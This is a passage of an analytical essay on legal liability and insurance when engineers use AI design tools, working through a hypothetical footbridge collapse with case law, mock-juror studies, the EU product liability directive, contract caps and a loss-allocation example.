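Engineers may eventually have to explain why they didn't use AI. The best-known precedent is The T.J. Hooper, a US case that Learned Hand decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

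Under this precedent, the footbridge's engineer could be negligent for not running a $50 AI check that reliably found missing load cases, even if few other engineers used it. The precedent applies less clearly to an AI checker that raises twenty false alarms per bridge. The radio was cheap and its benefit was easy to understand, but such a checker could take hours of an engineer's time and distract from the real danger. The claimant would also have to prove that the checker available on the day of the review would probably have found this omission.

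Another limit is that tug owners weren't members of a profession, and courts usually give more weight to accepted practice when they judge doctors or engineers. A famous exception is Helling v. Carey (1974). Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Courts have rarely overridden a profession's accepted practice in this way since.

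The taskforce asks whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism would have used AI. This test doesn't rely on Hand's reasoning, and it makes professional guidance and expert evidence important. The taskforce's example, as reported by Mills & Reeve, is a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that is very good at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The equivalent for engineers isn't clear yet. The ACEC Research Institute warns engineering firms that, as AI becomes more common, they may be asked why they did or didn't use a particular AI-assisted review.

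*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a human in the loop who is required by Australian law to use a system and is also held legally responsible for the outcome. A reviewing engineer could be in the same position, and would need permission to overrule the system and enough time to decide when to do so.

### Court sanctions and damages

Courts have punished many lawyers for relying on AI, which is different from ordering them to compensate a client. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together, Ayinde and Al-Haroun. In Al-Haroun, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. In Ayinde, a judge had already ordered a barrister and a law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs.

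A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 because nearly all the quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

These courts were protecting their own proceedings, so nobody had to prove that the lawyer's mistake had changed the result, although a client seeking damages would have to. If the case was hopeless even without the invented citations, the client may have lost nothing. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence* suggests that failing to verify AI material could support a negligence claim, but that is a prediction about future cases. No published judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have awarded damages against an engineer, or any other professional, for negligently relying on AI.

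Clients can get money back without going to court. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000, after a report the firm had prepared partly with AI turned out to contain invented references. Other disputes have probably ended in private settlements.

Lawsuits have followed new medical technology more and more quickly. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Berlin found that the first suit in Cook County, Illinois, came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Engineering cases may take longer because design flaws come to light slowly.

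### What mock jurors decided

Without real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

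Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts rather than juries.

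| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected, gave high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| High dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Rejected, gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Participants saw a doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of the standard treatment as the most careless. When the AI recommended the high dose, giving the standard dose instead didn't make the doctor look more careful. In 2020 participants rated that choice slightly less reasonable than following the AI, but the difference had almost disappeared among US adults by 2023. Rejecting standard advice lowered ratings by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.71 in 2023.

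Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality, one a brain bleed and the other in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

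In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI's "all clear" was wrong reduced the 50% to about a third. Juries might therefore be harsher on an engineer who overruled a correct AI warning than on one who missed the same load case as the AI. This gives engineers a reason to accept every warning, even when the result is a needlessly heavy bridge.

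The order of work also affected the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, published in March 2026. The AI correctly flagged a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same injury in each version, so participants credited the more careful process. An engineer who lists the load cases before opening the AI's draft might get similar credit, even if the engineer still misses the error.

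Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), however, found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when an AI, instead of the audit team, had selected the unusual transactions to follow up. The jurors seem to have distrusted the decision to use an AI at all. In the cancer experiments, the hospital already used the AI routinely, so people's reactions may depend on whether using AI seems normal in the profession.

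No published experiment appears to have tested how jurors judge engineers who rely on AI. We can't use the percentages from radiology to estimate the odds in a footbridge case, where the reviewer is checking a design that the AI produced. The experiments also leave out most of a trial. *The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence* found that independent experts' recommendations affected jurors' verdicts, depending on how credible the experts seemed. English judges decide negligence claims against engineers without a jury, and many construction disputes, in England and elsewhere, go to arbitration.

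### Proposals to change the standard

Htin, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest, argues that negligence law should require more of the companies that build and deploy AI, because human reviewers can't always do what the law assumes they can. If a reviewer can't see the patterns the AI has found, the burden of a precaution in Hand's formula becomes almost infinite. A court might then find that nobody was negligent, or decide with hindsight that somebody must have been.

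Htin proposes requiring companies that deploy AI to design the reviewer's job around human limits. They might deliberately slow reviewers down, for example by having them record their own reasoning before they see the AI's answer, and might train them on cases where the AI fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough for people to oversee. Developers and deploying companies would both have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

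Htin proposes that courts presume a developer negligent if its AI causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard, such as NIST's. Texas already gives some protection to developers who comply with such a standard.

The duty on companies is the most useful part for engineering. A claimant could ask why the firm allowed two hours for the footbridge and never trained the engineer to look for missing load cases, as well as what the engineer overlooked. But ordinary negligence law already lets claimants ask such questions, so the duty would clarify expectations more than it would create a new right.

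Htin also overstates how precise the result would be. If a company skips a cheap design step and serious harm follows, Htin says the breach would be "mathematically evident". The formula also depends on the probability of harm and how much the step would have reduced it, so skipping a cheap step isn't always negligent.

The presumption against developers also fits the footbridge case poorly. Engineers could quickly trace the collapse to the missing load case, but it might be impossible to explain why the AI omitted it. A court would have to decide which explanation counts. The defence could also be too easy to establish, because a developer can document every step of a risk-management process and still sell a tool that omits wind loads.

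*Acting with AI* (2026) instead proposes judging developers by a "Reasonable Agent" standard and using the full log of exchanges between the person and the AI as the main evidence. For the footbridge, the log could show whether the engineer asked about crowds and wind and received a false assurance, or never asked. It would contain little about checks the engineer made on paper, so a firm would still need its own records.

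Legislators have been reluctant to change the rules for proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have changed court procedure to make claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that nothing has replaced it. For now, a claimant who blames an engineer's review will usually have to prove negligence under rules that courts developed long before AI.

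## How loss is shared among engineer, firm, AI developer and insurer

An engineer who loses a negligence case over the footbridge is unlikely to have $10 million, so most of the money must come from others. The engineer's firm may have to pay, and the AI developer may have to compensate the injured people or reimburse the firm. Contracts can then shift the loss again, and insurance can spread it. Any loss that none of these covers stays with the firm, the engineer or the injured people.

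### The employer's liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people whom an employee negligently harms in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Claimants therefore usually sue the engineering firm, which probably has more money than the engineer. The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, so a freelance engineer who seals AI drawings may have no employer to share the claim.

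A firm is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, but not for an AI's mistakes. If an intern carelessly leaves out a load case, the firm is liable. When an AI leaves it out, the firm is vicariously liable only if an employee was negligent in choosing, using or checking the tool. Replacing the intern with an AI can therefore make an injured person's case harder, even though the mistake and the injury are the same.

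Employees also remain personally liable. In 2010 a Florida appeal court held that a geologist could not rely on the liability cap in his company's contract. The legislature responded in 2013 with a law that lets a firm's contract protect its individual design professionals, but only from claims for financial loss, so an injured pedestrian could still sue the engineer.

English law lets an employer recover compensation it has paid from the employee whose negligence caused the loss. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then successfully sued the son in the company's name. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, so employees' protection there depends partly on that agreement.

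### A claim against the developer in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate injured people even if it took reasonable care, so a claim against an AI developer can succeed without proof of negligence. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The explanatory recitals in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an earlier print of the same law, treat AI providers as manufacturers, whether customers install the software or use it online.

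The directive treats an AI design tool as a product. An ordinary set of drawings is information, which is not a product, and the engineer who supplies it is providing a service. The directive doesn't apply to services as such. But if the AI produces a file that directly controls a machine, such as one that cuts the bridge's steel, the directive treats that file as a product, and a firm that supplied it could be liable as a manufacturer.

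A firm could also become a manufacturer by building its own AI tool, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its rules can apply from the first commercial use. The same could happen to a firm that retrains a commercial model on its old bridge designs, if this changes what the model does and creates risks that the original developer had not foreseen. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, concludes that a business doesn't become a manufacturer by using ChatGPT internally, which seems right for a tool that somebody else made.

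A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the footbridge tool's developer couldn't defeat a claim merely because it had told engineers to verify every output. The developer could still argue that nobody expects an AI's draft to be safe before an engineer has checked it. This argument would be weaker for a tool sold to find missing load cases, because courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

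The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the tool was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
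- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI works. For the footbridge, experts might show that the tool often omits the combination of crowd and wind, even if they don't find out why. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

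An injured pedestrian gets this help with evidence when suing the developer but not when suing the engineering firm, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only human beings have a right to compensation under the directive, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss.

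Suppose $8 million of the footbridge loss is the city's cost of clearing the wreckage and building a new bridge, and $2 million is compensation for injured pedestrians. The directive would help only with the $2 million. The city would have to rely on contract or negligence law for the rest.

The right to compensation also normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. The period starts when the software is released, not when the footbridge opens, though a substantial modification starts a new one. If the footbridge fell after the period ended, anyone hurt would probably have to prove negligence.

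EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany passed its law in October, but Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement the directive too. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does, so injured people in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules.

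National laws will also differ on whether to allow a defence for developers who prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. An AI developer might therefore be liable for an undiscoverable fault in Finland but not in Germany.

### Whether software is a product in the United States

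American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible personal property but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Some courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them much like instruments.

In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, but it suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be more like an aeronautical chart, which other courts had treated as a product. An AI design tool resembles a chart when it calculates the force in a beam, but it is closer to a book when it explains which loads matter.

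Later cases haven't resolved this. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that assessed whether New Jersey defendants could safely await trial at home was not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies after a teenage user of its chatbot died by suicide. The claims could cover the app's design but not the ideas its chatbot expressed. The footbridge claimants would therefore do better to argue that the tool had no check for required load cases than that its written advice was wrong.

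If a court decides the tool isn't a product, the claimants can still sue its developer for negligence, such as skipping tests that would have exposed the missing load case.

### Whether the engineer's review protects the developer

Under the EU directive, when a defective product and a third party's mistake together cause damage, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. This largely prevents a developer from defending such a claim by arguing that the engineer's approval was the real cause of the accident. The developer would have to pay an injured pedestrian in full and then use national law to seek a share from the engineering firm.

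In the United States, a later person's negligence can break the chain of causation, but usually not if it was foreseeable. A developer that tells engineers to look for errors would struggle to argue that an engineer missing one was unforeseeable. It would have a stronger argument if the engineer had found the fault and sealed the drawings anyway.

Medicine has a more specific rule for products that reach people through an expert, called the learned intermediary doctrine. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors, who know the patients and decide who gets the drug. An engineer similarly stands between an AI developer and the people who cross a bridge, who couldn't act on a warning about load cases.

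But the doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't generally excuse a defective design, and it protects a company only if its warning to the expert was good enough. An engineer who reads "Outputs may contain errors" has little idea where to look, so a better warning would name the specific error to check for, such as "This tool may omit combined crowd and wind loads on decks wider than four metres."

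In 2017 Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeons, because the hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot and how they trained. Engineering firms make similar decisions about AI tools. If American courts applied this reasoning to engineering, a developer would have good reason to warn both the director who buys its tool and the engineers who use it.

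### Supplier terms and indemnities

Developers protect themselves mainly by contract. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users require them to check outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The terms also cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Caps tied to a year's fees are common in business software too. Autodesk, which makes widely used design software, states in its terms that its products are tools to assist users and do not replace professional judgement or independent testing.

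American courts often enforce caps like these between businesses. In M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline (2000), a bug in bidding software led a construction company to underbid a Seattle hospital job by $1.95 million. The developer already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington's Supreme Court still upheld a licence term that limited the developer's liability to the licence fee.

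These terms bind the customer, but not a pedestrian who never agreed to them. The EU directive goes further and forbids any contract from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive.

An indemnity shifts loss more directly, because one party promises to cover another's liability. Several large AI companies offer to indemnify business customers against copyright claims over their models' outputs, but they don't normally cover claims over engineering failures such as a bridge collapse. An engineering firm may instead have agreed to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the firm's use of the tool.

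Clients also try to pass losses to the engineer, though some states limit this. California, for example, generally stops clients from making design professionals indemnify them for more than the professionals' own share of fault. A promise to cover losses beyond those caused by ordinary negligence can also be uninsured. NSPE warns that professional liability policies exclude liability that exists only because of a contract and don't cover promises of perfect work.

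The ACEC Research Institute reports that some infrastructure owners have begun to add AI clauses to engineering contracts, covering matters such as disclosure, approval, confidentiality and limits on sensitive projects. Most owners it interviewed cared little whether a firm used AI, and one said, "I care whether the answer is right." PEGNL advises engineers to have their contracts clarify who is liable for AI-influenced work. This advice is useful for client contracts, but a small firm is unlikely to persuade a large AI developer to change its standard terms.

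### Professional indemnity insurance

Professional indemnity insurance covers a professional or firm against claims of negligent service. A policy usually protects the firm's employees too, and pays legal fees as well as damages. In the United States, those fees often count against the policy limit, so a $300,000 defence would leave $1.7 million of a $2 million policy for the claimants.

These policies normally cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the engineer did the work. A firm could seal the footbridge design in 2026 under a policy with no AI exclusion and face the claim in 2030 under one that has such an exclusion, so checking the policy only when the design is sealed is not enough.

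Much recent attention has gone to a different kind of insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, whose forms many US insurers use. Two exclude injury and property damage, one from general liability policies and the other from cover for products and completed work. The third excludes only harms such as defamation.

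None of the three is a professional indemnity form, and an engineering firm's general liability policy usually excludes professional services, so these forms matter more to contractors and AI developers. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the forms can leave gaps in cover when contractors use AI to coordinate designs, and could put a contractor in breach of its own contracts. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, with no replacement available from state-licensed insurers. If the developer and the contractor both lose their cover, the engineering firm's policy may be the only one left, which gives claimants another reason to blame the engineer.

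Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional indemnity policies, which American insurers often call errors and omissions (E&O). According to a broker's press release from MarketersMedia (2026), the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion that names ChatGPT and applies to E&O and some other policies. Most policies for architects and engineers don't seem to exclude AI yet. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that some British insurers are expressly stating that they cover AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

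Insurers may narrow an exclusion for a firm that can show how it controls AI. Another broker's press release, carried by KBEW 98 Country, mentions written AI policies, procedures for verifying outputs, and approval by a licensed professional. It also describes an exception that restores cover for supervised use of AI. Brokers sell this kind of advice, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the insurance policies themselves.

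The footbridge claim could depend on the wording of that exception. If it requires only a licensed engineer's approval, the seal may be enough. If it requires "adequate" supervision, the insurer could refuse to pay because the two-hour review was inadequate. The firm would then lose its cover for the carelessness it bought insurance against.

A firm also has to answer an insurer's questions about AI accurately. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can reduce a payment if a business failed to disclose something that would have led to a higher premium. If the firm paid a premium of £40,000 but the insurer would have charged £50,000 if it had known about the AI, the insurer may pay only 80% of the claim. If the failure to disclose was deliberate or reckless, the firm can lose all its cover.

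The ACEC Research Institute recommends that engineering firms reassess their insurance and check that their contracts stay up to date as they use more AI. Firms worried about large claims may be able to buy more cover, since Lockton's *Architects & engineers professional liability (A&E)* describes plenty of available insurance even as demand for higher limits grows.

### Dividing the $10 million

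Suppose a court finds the engineering firm 60% at fault for the footbridge collapse and the AI developer 40%. The claimants can recover the whole $10 million, the firm's policy pays up to $2 million, and the firm's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at $50,000. This example leaves out legal fees and the policy's deductible.

Under several liability, each party pays the claimants only its own share. The firm owes $6 million, of which its insurer pays $2 million. The developer owes $4 million. The cap doesn't reduce what the developer owes here, because the claimants never agreed to it.

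Under joint and several liability, the claimants may collect the full amount from either party. If they choose the firm, it must pay $10 million, including the insurer's $2 million. It can then seek contribution, a payment from another wrongdoer towards their shared liability. With full contribution, the developer repays $4 million, and everyone ends up in the same position as under several liability. If the cap limits contribution, the developer repays only $50,000.

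| How the claimants are paid | Developer bears | Insurer bears | Firm bears | Firm bears with an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Joint and several, firm pays first, full contribution | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Joint and several, firm pays first, cap limits contribution | $50,000 | $2 million | $7.95 million | $9.95 million |
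| Joint and several, developer pays first, full contribution | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |

The cap can therefore save the developer $3.95 million or nothing, depending on whom the claimants pursue. If they collect from the developer first, it can recover the firm's $6 million share but still bears its own $4 million. An indemnity from the firm could require the firm to repay that $4 million too.

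Whether a contractual liability cap limits contribution varies by jurisdiction. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 preserves express contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution, though a court may also consider whether a supplier's standard term is reasonable. The rules differ among American states. The clause's wording also matters, because a cap on claims "under this agreement" might not affect a separate legal right to contribution after someone outside the contract is injured.

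The table assumes everyone can pay. Suppose the firm has only $1 million of its own. Under several liability, the claimants would receive $3 million from the firm and its insurer and $4 million from the developer, leaving them $3 million short. If the firm's policy excluded AI, they would be $5 million short. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full $10 million from the developer, which would then bear whatever it couldn't recover from the firm.

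Some places combine the two rules. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible. The firm would owe $10 million there and the developer $4 million. If the firm couldn't pay, its liability for the whole loss would not help the claimants.

If the firm's money runs out, claimants may also pursue the engineer personally. An AI exclusion in the firm's policy would usually remove the engineer's cover as well as the firm's, although the engineer probably had no say in choosing the policy.

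### Who can reduce the risk more cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI keeps making the same omission, that party will often be the developer, which can correct the fault once for every customer.

Suppose 2,000 firms use a tool for a total of 50,000 designs a year, and 1 in 1,000 lacks a critical load case, leaving 50 dangerous designs. For $3 million a year, the developer could add a check that catches 40 of these errors, or $75,000 per error caught. Alternatively, engineers could spend half an hour on every design listing the load cases themselves. At $200 an hour, this would cost $5 million a year. If it caught 60% of the errors, or 30, the cost would be about $167,000 per error caught.

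The engineers' lists are still worth paying for, even though the developer's check is cheaper. The check leaves ten dangerous designs, and engineers using the lists would catch six of them at a cost of about $833,000 each, far less than the $10 million cost of a collapse. Engineers are also better able to prevent errors that depend on the site, such as soft ground or a new concert hall next door.

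A liability cap can discourage the cheaper precaution. If every dangerous design eventually caused a $10 million loss, the developer's check would prevent $400 million of losses a year. But if the developer's liability were capped at $50,000 per collapse, the check would save it at most $2 million in compensation, less than the $3 million the check costs. The developer might add the check anyway to protect its reputation, but its contracts would give it little financial reason to. If the developer instead paid 40% of each loss, the check would save it $160 million.

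Developers can reasonably reply that a tool costing $50,000 a year can't come with unlimited insurance. Even with the check, ten collapses a year at $4 million each would cost the developer $40 million, or $20,000 per customer, if engineers caught none of the remaining errors. Customers would probably pay this through higher prices. However, they already bear that risk under a cap, and with higher prices they could at least see which tools are more dangerous. These figures are invented, and a developer would need real data on errors and collapses to set the price.

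The reply is stronger for the developer of a general-purpose model than for a company that turns the model into a structural design tool, because the toolmaker can better price the risk. A small toolmaker may not have $4 million, so engineering firms would need it to carry insurance as well as accept liability.

I think reviewing engineers and their firms bear some risks that developers could reduce more cheaply, mainly faults repeated across many customers' designs. The EU directive moves part of this risk to developers, but only for losses that injured people can claim. For other losses, a firm with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on the developer's liability, and no cap for faults that the developer knew about and didn't disclose. Under a term like that, the Seattle contractor could have claimed its $1.95 million.
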